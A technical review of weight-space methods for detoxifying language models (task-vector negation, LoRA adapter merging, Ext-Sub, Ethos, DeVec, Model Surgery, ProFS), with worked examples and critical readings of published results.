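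The negated models are harder to compare because they use different values of λ. The second-order argument implies that the logarithm of perplexity is quadratic in λ, which allows a rough correction. For each method, the toxic, original and negated models give three points on the curve. At λ = 1, the fitted curves give a perplexity of about 17.8 for the full fine-tune and 17.7 for (IA)³, compared with the 16.67 measured for LoRA. Three points determine a quadratic exactly, so the fit can't be checked against other data, but the estimates give no sign that having the fewest parameters protected (IA)³ from higher perplexity.

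LoRA trains few numbers but changes many weights. The change it adds to each matrix must be a low-rank product, BA, but that product generally alters every entry. For the query and value matrices of GPT-2 Large, that comes to about 118 million weights, or 15% of the model.

Where the change falls may matter more. LoRA altered only attention here, while the full fine-tune altered everything. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) offers some indirect support from work on making models refuse harmful requests. At matched rates of refusing harmful requests, subtracting one LoRA fine-tune from another, with adapters on all the linear layers, almost always made the model refuse more harmless requests than an edit restricted to a selected circuit did. But the GPT-2 adapters were also trained differently, with a learning rate 50 times higher than the full fine-tune's and twice as many passes through the data. Zhang and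 colleagues used only rank 8 on GPT-2. A proper test would vary LoRA's rank and location while holding the rest fixed.

### Combining two adapters

GPT-2 has no existing adapter, so the edit consists only of the negated toxic adapter. Many chat models have a LoRA adapter trained to make them follow instructions, and a detoxified version has to combine that adapter with the negated toxic one.

Zhang and colleagues define adding two adapters as adding their A matrices and, separately, their B matrices. This gives a different result from adding the products BA. For example, if each matrix were a single number, one adapter might have B = 2 and A = 3, and the other B = 1 and A = 4. Their products are 6 and 4, which add up to 10, but adding the matrices first gives (2 + 1) × (3 + 4) = 21. The extra 11 comes from multiplying each adapter's B by the other's A (2 × 4 + 1 × 3), and neither adapter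 was trained to produce those terms.

*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) compared merging A and B separately with merging their products, using image models and adapters for eight tasks. The smallest model's average accuracy was 62.4% when A and B were merged separately and 74.1% when the products were merged. With the largest model, the gap shrank to about four points (75.7% against 79.8%).

Adding the A and B matrices separately can still work if the A matrices are similar. If they are identical, averaging the B matrices gives exactly the average of the products. *HydraOpt* (2025) found that trained A matrices resemble one another more than B matrices do, at least in adapters for a small Llama 3.2 model. Zhang and colleagues also started their adapters from the same random A, which should help.

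Adding the A and B matrices separately is riskier when the adapters start from different random numbers. The order of the rows in A is arbitrary, as long as the columns of B follow the same order, so this method can combine unrelated rows. *SpectR* (2025) describes this problem and avoids it by averaging the adapters' final outputs. The harm may be modest in practice. When Zhang and colleagues merged adapters with different starting points, the gains from merging fell only slightly, but their tests covered adding skills and did not include detoxification.

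Software can also avoid the problem. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes a "linear" option, which adds the A matrices together and the B matrices together, and a "cat" option, which places the matrices side by side. The "cat" option gives the exact sum of the products but makes the adapter larger.

### Detoxifying Alpaca-LoRA

Zhang and colleagues then tried negation on Alpaca-LoRA, a 2023 chat model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA with a LoRA adapter. Training a toxic version requires instructions paired with toxic replies, so they used toxic comments from Civil Comments as the replies and produced instructions to match.

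GPT-4 wrote 103 example instructions, which the researchers reviewed by hand. They showed ChatGPT five of these at a time and asked it to guess the instruction that had led to each remaining comment. For example, the instruction for an insulting comment about someone who had hired consultants was to state the criticism of that person. ChatGPT sometimes refused because the comment was toxic, and filtering out those refusals left 26,792 pairs of instructions and comments.

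Next they continued training the Alpaca-LoRA adapter θ on these pairs to get θ_toxic. The change between the two is what toxic training added, so they subtracted λ times that change:

new adapter = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ) = (1 + λ)θ − λθ_toxic

At λ = 0.4, the value they used, this is 1.4θ − 0.4θ_toxic. The effect of the formula depends on how one applies it to A and B. Suppose the original adapter has A = 2 and B = 3, with a product of 6, and toxic training moves them to 2.2 and 3.5, with a product of 7.7. The new product should be a little below 6.

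| Way of applying the formula | New A | New B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the products | – | – | 5.32 |
| To A and B alike | 1.92 | 2.8 | 5.38 |
| Flipping the toxic adapter's sign only in B | 3.68 | 2.8 | 10.30 |

Applying the formula to both matrices works here because the toxic adapter started from the original one, so the two differ only slightly. Flipping the sign only in B is right for a single adapter, but here it would nearly double the original adapter's effect. Taken literally, the paper's definitions describe flipping only B, and AdapterHub attributes that rule to Zhang and colleagues. They probably didn't use it in this experiment, since the edited model answered ordinary instructions about as well as before.

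To test the model, the researchers had GPT-4 write instructions for comments from the Civil Comments test set, and chose 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions. GPT-4 also rated the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and human judges compared the two models' replies in random order.

| Instructions | Measure | Alpaca-LoRA | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic replies | 20% | 6% |
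| | Average toxicity score | 0.321 | 0.158 |
| | Helpfulness | 6.85 | 7.13 |
| | Preferred by human judges | 24% | 36% |
| Normal | Toxic replies | 0% | 0% |
| | Average toxicity score | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| | Helpfulness | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| | Preferred by human judges | 31% | 27% |

The judges called the remaining comparisons ties. The drop from 20 toxic replies to 6 is convincing even with only 100 instructions. The human preferences are unconvincing because a split of 36 to 24 could easily arise by chance. The researchers also acted as the judges, and they agreed with one another 78% of the time on the 50 pairs they used to check agreement.

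Some of the "toxic instructions" were mild, because an instruction counted as toxic if Detoxify scored it above just 0.01. One example only asks for a description of people who express foolish opinions. Others invite abuse. When told to insult someone on the internet, Alpaca-LoRA did so, while the edited model declined. This surprised the researchers, because the toxic training data contained nothing like a refusal. GPT-4 gave the insult a helpfulness score of 1 and the refusal a 10, so on toxic instructions the helpfulness score partly measures politeness. The small improvement from 6.85 to 7.13 is therefore weak evidence that the model became more useful.

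Some disparaging replies remained after the edit. When asked whether a certain politician was intelligent, both models answered no in identical words. Detoxify scored that reply at only 0.023, so it barely affects the toxicity figures.

### Practical limits

A toxic adapter fits only the model it was trained on. Another architecture usually has matrices of different sizes, and even where the sizes match, the same change can have a different effect on different weights. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon found public adapters that did not match the version of the base model they were supposed to fit. They also found others that barely changed the model, so subtracting them would do almost nothing.

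Each new model also needs its own λ. The GPT-2 adapters needed 1.0 and 0.6, and Alpaca-LoRA needed 0.4. Lu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their own approach, which applied one detoxifying text derived from GPT-2 XL to several other models without tuning it for each. The starting values of A matter only when two adapters are merged, so they cause no alignment problem when a single adapter is subtracted from a plain model.

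The adapter is small enough to store and share easily. At two bytes per number, the GPT-2 LoRA adapter takes up about 3 megabytes, compared with about 1.5 gigabytes for the model. But sharing the detoxifying adapter also gives people the toxic one, because the two differ only in the signs of the numbers in B. Anyone can flip those signs back and recreate the toxic model, which wrote toxic text about a third of the time in the GPT-2 test. Merging the negated adapter into the weights before release does not hide the toxic change if the original model is public, because subtracting the edited weights from the original ones recovers it, up to its scale.

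Projects differ in how they share toxic data and adapters. On Hugging Face, a site for models and data, jinghan23 hosts the toxic instruction pairs in *DatasetofPEMCompostition* as an 11.5-megabyte file that people can download only after agreeing to share their contact details. The code page for *Ext Sub*, a later project that tries to extract only the unwanted part of an adapter, lists a toxic adapter for LLaMA-7B among its released models.

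The added risk is probably modest for these models, since toxic comments are easy to find and training an adapter takes little compute. Restricting the training data may also become less effective as methods improve. *Reveal and Release* (2025), which builds on the work of Zhang and colleagues, searches for prompts that make a model generate the unwanted text, then trains the unlearning adapters on it.

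## What else does a toxic task vector contain, and can it be left in place?

A model fine-tuned on toxic online comments learns their style and length as well as their toxicity, and if the training data consists of instructions and replies, it also gets practice in following instructions. The toxic task vector contains all of these changes, so plain negation subtracts them together. Several methods try to divide the vector into a component shared with modules trained on harmless text and a toxicity-specific component, and then subtract only the toxicity-specific one. These methods usually work better than plain negation, but more of the gain seems to come from the harmless text they use for comparison than from the algebra that separates the components.

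### What plain negation costs

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that plain negation cut Llama-2-7B's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3, but also weakened the model's other abilities. Its scores fell on BBH, which contains hard reasoning puzzles (39.0 to 30.1), MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions (41.7 to 37.8), and TyDiQA, which asks questions in several languages (48.1 to 43.4). Its perplexity rose from 6.10 to 7.69. Only its score on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, held steady (14.6 to 14.7), and the original model was already poor at those. Training the toxic copy for longer generally made negation remove more toxicity, but by the time it removed nearly as much as the best method in the comparison, the model's general ability had dropped a lot.

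These losses do not prove that the toxic task vector contained reasoning or knowledge, because any large edit can raise the loss on ordinary text. The loss curves upwards on both sides of the original weights. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that adding a toxic task vector to OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model from Meta, lowered its perplexity slightly, from 12.52 to 12.42, while subtracting a multiple of the same vector raised it to 16.65. If only the size of the edit mattered, adding the vector would have raised perplexity too. So toxic training seems to have taught the model something useful for ordinary text, and subtracting the vector removed it. On GPT-2 Large, the two perplexities were closer (16.6 and 16.9), so the vector may have contained less that was useful for ordinary text.

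### Ext-Sub splits the toxic adapter row by row

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, found the same problem with adapters. They trained one LoRA adapter for LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions (the expert) and another on bad replies (the anti-expert), then subtracted λ times the anti-expert from the expert. Above λ = 0.6, the model's text became repetitive. In their clearest example, which uses an anti-expert trained on false answers, they asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster. At λ = 0.6, the model kept repeating that the tortoise moves slowly and steadily. At λ = 1, it produced a long string of near-identical one-line answers. They report a similar trend for the toxic adapter.

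Their remedy, extraction-before-subtraction (Ext-Sub), works row by row on the product BA of each adapter. Let v⁺ be a row of the expert and v⁻ the matching row of the toxic adapter.

1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum, v°, points halfway between them, and Hu and colleagues treat it as the direction of general ability.
2. Project v⁻ onto v°. This gives the shared component of the toxic row.
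3. Subtract the shared component from v⁻, which leaves the toxicity-specific component.
4. Subtract λ times the toxicity-specific component from v⁺.

For example, let v⁺ be (3, 4) and v⁻ be (4, 3), which both have length 5. Scaled to length 1, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their sum is (1.4, 1.4), which lies on the diagonal. The part of v⁻ along the diagonal is (3.5, 3.5), which leaves (0.5, −0.5) as the toxicity-specific component.

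| λ | Direct subtraction | Part along the diagonal | Ext-Sub | Part along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) | (3, 4) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 2.2) | (1.4, 1.4) | (2.7, 4.3) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2.5, 4.5) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| 2 | (−5, −2) | (−3.5, −3.5) | (2, 5) | (3.5, 3.5) |

Direct subtraction shrinks the component along the diagonal, removes it completely at λ = 1, and reverses it at larger λ. Ext-Sub leaves that component unchanged at every λ. Both methods make the same change perpendicular to the diagonal.

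### Why Ext-Sub tolerates a large λ

The four steps reduce to one line of algebra. If c is the cosine of the angle between the rows, the dot product of v⁻ with v° is |v⁻|(1 + c), and the squared length of v° is 2(1 + c). The projection of v⁻ onto v° is therefore ½|v⁻|v°, whatever the angle. Written out in terms of the two rows, this is

shared component = ½v⁻ + (|v⁻| / 2|v⁺|) v⁺

Subtracting λ times the rest of v⁻ from v⁺ gives

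**new row = (1 + λ|v⁻| / 2|v⁺|) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻**

Ext-Sub subtracts the toxic row at half strength and scales up the expert row. If the rows have equal length, the new row is (1 + λ/2)v⁺ − (λ/2)v⁻, which has the same form as the formula Zhang and colleagues used on Alpaca-LoRA.

This means that λ is on a different scale in Ext-Sub than in direct subtraction, which explains much of why a large λ does so little harm. For rows of equal length, Ext-Sub at λ = 1 gives the same row as direct subtraction at λ = 1/3, multiplied by 1.5. At λ = 2, it gives the same row as direct subtraction at λ = 0.5, multiplied by 2. Ext-Sub would need λ = 3 to match the proportions at which direct subtraction began to break down, and the best setting that Hu and colleagues report is 2.

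However, the lengths of the rows matter. If the toxic rows are only half as long as the expert's, Ext-Sub at λ = 2 corresponds to direct subtraction at about 0.67, where the text should already be repetitive. In that case, the stronger expert would have to be keeping the model fluent. One control would be to multiply the whole expert by a single number and then subtract the toxic adapter directly. If that worked as well, the row-by-row geometry would be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues compare Ext-Sub only with subtraction from an expert at its normal strength.

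An adapter of rank 32 can hold the edited adapter exactly, at twice the original size. Multiplying each row of BA by its own number changes only B, so the result is the sum of two products of rank 16. This addresses Hu and colleagues' warning that the edited adapter may no longer fit into two thin matrices.

Ext-Sub wrongly finds a shared component even when the rows have nothing in common. If v⁺ is (1, 0) and v⁻ is (0, 1), the method treats (0.5, 0.5) as general ability, although the rows are perpendicular. At λ = 1, the new row is (1.5, −0.5), which may still be a good edit, but not because the method found and protected a general skill. This case may be common, because unrelated rows with thousands of numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular.

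### Does Ext-Sub remove more toxicity?

Hu and colleagues trained the toxic adapter on the instruction pairs that Zhang and colleagues had made from Civil Comments, and tested it on the same 200 instructions, half of them toxic. They used two experts, trained on the instruction sets Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. Replies that Detoxify scored above 0.8 counted as toxic. The ability column averages six scores on exam questions, school maths and reasoning.

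| Expert | Edit | Average toxicity score | Toxic replies | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | None | 0.164 | 12.5% | 25.1 |
| | Direct subtraction, λ = 0.4 | 0.135 | 10.0% | 24.5 |
| | Ext-Sub, λ = 1.0 | 0.126 | 9.0% | 24.1 |
| | Ext-Sub, λ = 2.0 | 0.108 | 6.0% | 22.6 |
| WizardLM | None | 0.207 | 14.5% | 25.0 |
| | Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 0.201 | 16.0% | 25.1 |
| | Ext-Sub, λ = 1.0 | 0.195 | 13.5% | 24.2 |
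| | Ext-Sub, λ = 1.4 | 0.169 | 10.5% | 23.7 |

At its best settings, Ext-Sub left fewer toxic replies than direct subtraction with both the Alpaca-GPT4 expert (12 against 20) and the WizardLM expert (21 against 32). Either gap could be due to chance, but a smaller gap on OPT-6.7B (23 against 26) also favours Ext-Sub. The researchers considered only settings at which the replies were not too repetitive, but they seem to have chosen the best λ using the same instructions on which they report results.

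At λ = 2, Ext-Sub lowered the Alpaca-GPT4 expert's average ability score by 2.5 points, while direct subtraction lowered it by 0.6. Much of the loss was in school maths with written working, where the score fell from 11.5 to 6.5. That test had only 200 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The paper's conclusion that basic abilities survive largely intact is based on its experiments with false answers, where the losses were smaller. For toxicity, Ext-Sub extends the range of usable edits but has not clearly improved the trade-off between toxicity and ability. At λ = 1, Ext-Sub resulted in slightly fewer toxic replies than direct subtraction, but also slightly lower ability scores.

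### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

A simpler way to cancel what toxic and harmless training have in common is to train two copies of the model, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments from the same source. Fierro and Roger (2025) call this approach contrastive weight steering. It needs no projection:

new weights = θ₀ − λ(θ_toxic − θ_non-toxic)

Suppose the toxic copy has moved by (5, 2) and the non-toxic copy by (5, −1), where the first number is a change in writing style and the second a change in toxicity. Their difference is (0, 3), so subtracting it leaves the style unchanged. The starting weights also cancel, because both copies began from the same model. The difference still contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of comments, including any difference in topic. Centring plays a related role in projection methods.

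The best evidence for this approach comes from Ethos, although its main idea is different. Gao and colleagues first fine-tune the model on about 23,000 comments with a toxicity score of zero. They then apply SVD to each weight matrix of that non-toxic model, which gives a set of output directions (the columns of a matrix U) and input directions (the columns of V). Next they rewrite the toxic task vector for that layer, ΔW, in these directions:

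S = Uᵀ ΔW V

Each entry of S measures how strongly toxic training changed the link between one input direction and one output direction. Gao and colleagues treat large entries as specific to toxicity and small ones as general knowledge, so they keep the large entries and set the small ones to zero. For example, if S had the rows (0.02, 0.50) and (−0.01, 0.03) and the cut-off were 0.1, only 0.50 would remain. They convert the filtered matrix back into a change in the weights and subtract λ times that change from the non-toxic model. They set the cut-off relative to the largest entry, after trying several values on small models.

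The filter relies on the assumption that the pretrained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so further training on similar material changes it little. But the model was also trained on plenty of toxic text. Further training on toxicity it had already learned well would also produce small changes, which the filter would treat as general knowledge. A large change could also reflect a new writing style rather than toxicity.

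A version without the filter adds the non-toxic task vector and subtracts λ times the toxic one. At λ = 1 this is the same as contrastive weight steering. In a further test, shown in the last row below, Gao and colleagues kept the filter but dropped the non-toxic fine-tune.

| Edit to OPT-1.3B | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 0.222 | 12.52 |
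| Plain negation | 1.0% | 0.037 | 16.65 |
| Non-toxic fine-tune, no filter | 1.0% | 0.020 | 12.68 |
| Non-toxic fine-tune and filter (Ethos) | 0.0% | 0.014 | 12.59 |
| Filter only | 1.5% | 0.045 | 16.60 |

The non-toxic fine-tune accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Without any filter, it lowered perplexity from 16.65 to 12.68, while the filter alone lowered it only to 16.60. The filter's effect on toxicity is also hard to distinguish from chance. Every share in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of 200 texts, so the difference between 1.0% and 0.0% would be two texts. The unfiltered version does almost as well as the full method, so cancellation is a simpler explanation of the last row than the one Gao and colleagues give, which is that the non-toxic fine-tune aligns the two sets of directions and so lets the filter work.

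The comparison somewhat disadvantages plain negation because all the methods used the same λ. Gao and colleagues report that values above 0.5 severely damaged the model edited by plain negation, so a smaller value might have given it a better balance of toxicity and perplexity.

They also used the filter to make GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, forget passages it had memorised. The unwanted text had no harmless counterpart, so they fine-tuned only on the passages. Before negation, the larger GPT-Neo reproduced 44.7% of the passages exactly. At the stronger of two settings, plain negation reduced this to 3.8%, with a perplexity of 11.80, and the filtered version reduced it to 4.4%, with a perplexity of 11.77. The filter again made little difference.

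The last toxicity test used Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had trained to follow instructions. Ordinary instruction data replaced the non-toxic comments, so the unfiltered method was direct subtraction, as in Hu and colleagues' baseline. On the 200 instructions from Zhang and colleagues, direct subtraction reduced toxic replies from 21 to 12, and the filtered method reduced them to 10. Perplexity barely changed, and the edited models did about as well as the original on five benchmarks, including programming and exam questions. Direct subtraction can evidently work well at a moderate λ.

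Comments labelled non-toxic help only if the labels are correct. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the comments labelled non-toxic in Jigsaw, a collection of rated online comments, the model's toxicity score on ToxiGen rose from 79.1 to 86.7. They attribute the increase to wrong labels, citing abusive comments marked as harmless. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by using only Civil Comments with a toxicity score of zero.

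### DeVec compares the toxic vector with several others

One harmless fine-tune cancels only what it shares with the toxic one. Damirchi and colleagues developed DeVec, which compares the toxic task vector with a pool of others and treats the overlaps as shared.

In each layer, a task vector is a matrix of weight changes, and its column space contains every output that the change can produce. SVD gives a set of perpendicular directions U spanning that space, and the matrix P = UUᵀ projects any vector onto it. DeVec multiplies the toxic task vector's projection matrix, P₁, by another task vector's, P₂. An eigenvector of the product P₁P₂ is a vector that the product only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A direction that lies in both column spaces is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, because the product leaves it unchanged. If a toxic direction is perpendicular to the other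 space, the product maps it to zero, so its eigenvalue is 0.

Fine-tuned models rarely share a direction exactly, so Damirchi and colleagues count any direction with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as shared. They project the toxic task vector onto these directions and subtract that projection from the vector, which leaves the toxicity-specific component.

Suppose each column space is a single line. The eigenvalue is then the squared cosine of the angle between the lines, which is 0.88 at 20 degrees and 0.75 at 30 degrees. DeVec's threshold of 0.85 corresponds to about 23 degrees, so it would classify the whole toxic change as shared and leave it in place at 20 degrees, but subtract all of it at 30. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a higher threshold made ability scores fall sharply as the edit got stronger, and a threshold of 0.8 left more toxicity behind.

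If fine-tuning changes a square matrix in every direction, as full fine-tuning usually does, the column space is the entire space and P is the identity matrix. Every toxic direction would then count as shared with a model fine-tuned this way, leaving nothing to subtract. The software presumably discards small singular values first, but the published method doesn't include that step.

With more than two task vectors, DeVec's general method multiplies their projections to find directions common to all of them. For toxicity, Damirchi and colleagues instead apply the method iteratively, removing overlaps between the toxic vector and the others. If they do this one model at a time, a direction counts as shared if it matches any one of the other vectors, so each additional model can only shrink the toxicity-specific component. This fits their finding that, as they strengthened the edit, ability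 fell more slowly with a larger pool of models, though a smaller vector would do less damage at a given strength anyway.

The choice of models is questionable. The main text describes seven public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, trained on subjects such as physics, Roman history and general instructions, and calls them unrelated to toxic text. The appendix lists ten, including Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained to avoid harmful replies, and two "uncensored" models. A column space does not distinguish between a direction and its opposite, so if Llama-2-Chat moves away from toxicity along the same line that the toxic copy follows towards it, DeVec can count that line as shared and leave it in place.

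### How the methods compare on Llama-2-7B

Damirchi and colleagues took their baseline results from Wang and colleagues, whose method does not use a task vector. Wang and colleagues first train a probe, a linear classifier, to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden state. The probe classified about 90% of new comments correctly, and its weights give a toxic direction. In Llama's feed-forward blocks, each row of a "gate" matrix helps set how strongly one value vector contributes to the output. Wang and colleagues pick the 16,384 gate rows most nearly opposite to the toxic direction, about 5% of the total, and add 1.08 times the probe's weight vector to each. These rows are usually inactive on toxic text. The edit is meant to activate them so that their value vectors push the output away from toxicity.

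The other baselines include DPO and three detoxification methods. Contrastive decoding trains extra input vectors to bring out toxicity, then subtracts their effect during generation. Safe activation switches on selected value vectors, and feature subtraction removes a toxic direction from the last layer's output. Lower scores are better for toxicity and perplexity, and higher scores are better for the four ability tests.

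| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicity-Prompts | Perplexity | Ability average | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 6.10 | 35.9 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| Non-toxic fine-tuning | 86.7 | 34.4 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 27.5 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.5 | 6.67 | 35.6 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 7.69 | 31.5 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
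| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 6.16 | 35.6 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 49.1 |
| Safe activation | 71.9 | 38.9 | 6.84 | 34.2 | 10.3 | 38.5 | 40.9 | 46.9 |
| Feature subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 7.76 | 21.6 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 21.3 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 6.53 | 34.9 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| DeVec, first vector | 32.1 | – | – | 34.2 | 14.9 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
| DeVec, second vector | – | 5.9 | – | 34.7 | 14.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 48.1 |

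DeVec has two rows because the researchers trained one toxic copy on ToxiGen and another on RealToxicityPrompts. The rows give one toxicity score per benchmark but two sets of ability scores, so each toxicity score presumably belongs to the vector from the same benchmark. The table therefore does not show that any single DeVec model does well on both benchmarks. The paper's claimed 47% reduction on ToxiGen is a drop of 47 percentage points, from 79.1 to 32.1, which is a 59% reduction in relative terms.

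DeVec removed far more toxicity than plain negation and kept more ability, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the vector. Damirchi and colleagues trained and tested DeVec on data from the same two benchmarks, and made up to 15 passes through the toxic training text. Wang and colleagues seem to have trained the plain-negation copy on Jigsaw comments. If that copy was never trained on text like ToxiGen's, plain negation's small effect on ToxiGen is less surprising. The same difference in data may also partly explain why DeVec beat Model Surgery on ToxiGen. The table does not include the most informative control, which would be plain negation of DeVec's own toxic vectors.

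Model Surgery has better controls. When Wang and colleagues replaced the toxic direction with a random one, the RealToxicityPrompts score fell only to 41.2. When they kept the toxic direction but added it to random gate rows, the score fell to 15.0, so on that benchmark the direction mattered more than the choice of rows. On ToxiGen neither variant worked, with scores of 76.9 and 74.5. The full method also worked on Mistral-7B, where the ToxiGen score fell from 83.1 to 32.5 and average ability only from 53.7 to 53.2. On Llama-2-70B the ToxiGen score fell much less, from 84.2 to 67.7.

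These ability scores are a poor measure of how well the edited models write. In one example, Wang and colleagues gave the model a sentence that broke off after a swear word. With an edit slightly weaker than the one in the table, the model continued "the doing. I want to talk about the doing." This text isn't toxic, but it isn't useful, and none of the four benchmarks would detect the problem.

### What counts as shared?

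The methods use different definitions of the shared component, and each needs different harmless material.

| Method | What it treats as shared | Harmless material |
|---|---|---|
| Ext-Sub | The part of each toxic row that points halfway towards the expert's row | One instruction adapter |
| Contrastive weight steering | Any change that both fine-tunes make | Non-toxic text |
| Ethos | Small changes, measured along the non-toxic model's main directions | Non-toxic text |
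| DeVec | Output directions that nearly coincide with another model's | A pool of fine-tuned models |

Each of these definitions treats the toxicity-specific component as whatever the harmless material fails to cover, with no reference to toxicity itself. If an expert learned only from polite questions and answers, the remainder could include slang, anger and informal spelling along with abuse. Non-toxic comments from the same website would cover more of the informal style, so they are a better comparison for removing toxic comments than physics problems or clinical notes, which are among the sources behind DeVec's pool.

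*Geometry of Values* (2026) applies the idea beyond toxicity, to change a model's ethical stance. It separates the directions for following instructions from those for preferences, then recombines them.

These four methods measure overlap from the weights alone, which doesn't show whether two changes affect the same text. DeVec, for example, would count an output direction as shared even if two fine-tunes altered it in response to completely different inputs. Wang and colleagues looked at the model's running state on actual text. They found that the toxic direction was almost perpendicular to the average state on maths problems and other benchmark questions, so adding it to the gate rows barely changed how those rows responded to such questions. They say this is why their edit preserved general ability.

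## How is a toxic subspace found and projected out of the weights?

ProFS, a projection method by Uppaal and colleagues, removes toxic directions from the feed-forward value matrices. It first appeared in May 2024 under the name DeTox. It cut toxicity by 44% on GPT-2 medium, in about 16 seconds on one graphics card, but by only 6% on OPT-6.7B.

### The algorithm

ProFS takes a set of N sentence pairs (500 in the main experiments), the number k of directions to delete, and the first layer to edit. At that layer and every layer above it, the procedure is:

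1. Run each sentence through the model and record the state at its last token. Stack the toxic states as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of X⁻.
2. Subtract one matrix from the other: T⁰ = X⁺ − X⁻.
3. Average the non-toxic states to get a vector μ, and delete each row's part along μ: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/|μ|²).
4. Apply SVD to T, keep the first k directions v₁ to vₖ, and build the projection matrix P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.
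5. Replace the value matrix W with (I − P)W.

The last token's state can reflect abuse earlier in the sentence because attention has already carried information forward to it. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds on ProFS but instead uses the average output of the feed-forward block for each sentence.

Step 3 is called centring, which is slightly misleading. Ordinary centring subtracts the same average from every row, whereas ProFS removes each row's component along μ, which can differ from row to row.

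### An example with three numbers

Suppose each of the model's states has three numbers. The first grows with common words like "the", the second grows with abuse, and the third varies with the topic.

| Pair | Non-toxic state | Toxic state | Difference | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0, 2) | (16, 3, 2) | (6, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (8, 0, 1) | (16, 4, 1) | (8, 4, 0) | (0, 4, 0) |
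| 3 | (12, 0, −3) | (12, 0, −2) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The "toxic" sentence in the third pair isn't toxic and differs only in topic. The average non-toxic state is (10, 0, 0), so centring sets the first number of every difference to zero. SVD then returns (0, 1, 0) with a singular value of 5, followed by (0, 0, 1) with a singular value of 1. With k = 1, the edit deletes the second number from every value vector.

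Without centring, the first direction would be about (0.89, 0.45, 0), which mostly represents common words. The table shows how each edit changes three value vectors.

| Value vector | Original | ProFS | No centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes insults | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 0, 1) | (−1.6, 3.2, 1) |
| Ordinary | (4, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 3) | (0.8, −1.6, 3) |
| Discourages insults | (1, −4, 2) | (1, 0, 2) | (1.8, −3.6, 2) |

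ProFS does not change the ordinary vector. The uncentred edit removes most of that vector's common-word component but leaves most of the toxicity in the first vector.

The paper's algorithm defines μ as the mean of the non-toxic states, but in a later walk-through Uppaal and colleagues describe it as the mean of the differences. Only the algorithm's definition makes sense for a reimplementation. In this example, the mean of the differences is about (4.7, 2.3, 0.3), and deleting its direction would remove nearly all of the first two rows, which hold the entire toxic signal.

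### What the directions look like as words

Comparing a direction with the stored vector for each token shows which words the direction would make more likely. Uppaal and colleagues made this comparison at layer 14 of GPT-2 medium.

| Direction | Best-matching tokens |
|---|---|
| Mean non-toxic state, μ | Commas, "and", "the", "in" |
| First | Swear words and sexual insults |
| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" |
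| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "paradigm", "empire" |

They read the first two directions as toxic and the next two as topics. The second direction is doubtful because "damn" and "stupid" are at least rude, but "really" and "kinda" are only informal. Deleting it may make the model more formal as well as less abusive. A different sample of 500 pairs gave very similar lists, so the informal words didn't appear by chance.

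The boundary between toxic and harmless directions also varies by layer. At layer 16, the third direction mixes sexual terms with "nearby" and "adjoining". The researchers label it toxic, but deleting two directions per layer leaves it in place.

To choose k, Uppaal and colleagues started with ScreeNot, a statistical procedure that estimates how many singular values to keep when a matrix contains noise. They capped its estimate at ten because they expected toxicity to occupy only a few directions. On 50 pairs, the estimate was most often two or three. They then tested candidate values and settled on two for GPT-2 medium and ten for every larger model. Ten was also the ScreeNot cap, and the published word lists all come from GPT-2, so it's unclear how many of the ten directions in Mistral or OPT have much to do with toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that ProFS depends heavily on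 k, because some toxicity survives if too few directions are removed, while removing too many can cost the model skills or stylistic traits.

### The factor model and its assumptions

The justification for ProFS comes from factor analysis, a branch of statistics that explains many measurements by a few hidden causes. Uppaal and colleagues assume that the states of a matched pair have this form:

toxic state = a⁺μ + Bf + Ch + u⁺

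non-toxic state = a⁻μ + Ch + u⁻

The frequent-word part is a multiple of μ. The columns of B are the toxic directions, and f states how much of each the sentence contains. C and h do the same for context, and u is noise. Subtracting the second state from the first cancels Ch, and centring removes the μ terms. What remains is the toxic part, minus anything it had along μ, plus noise. For N pairs, the rows together make

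T = F(B\*)ᵀ + G

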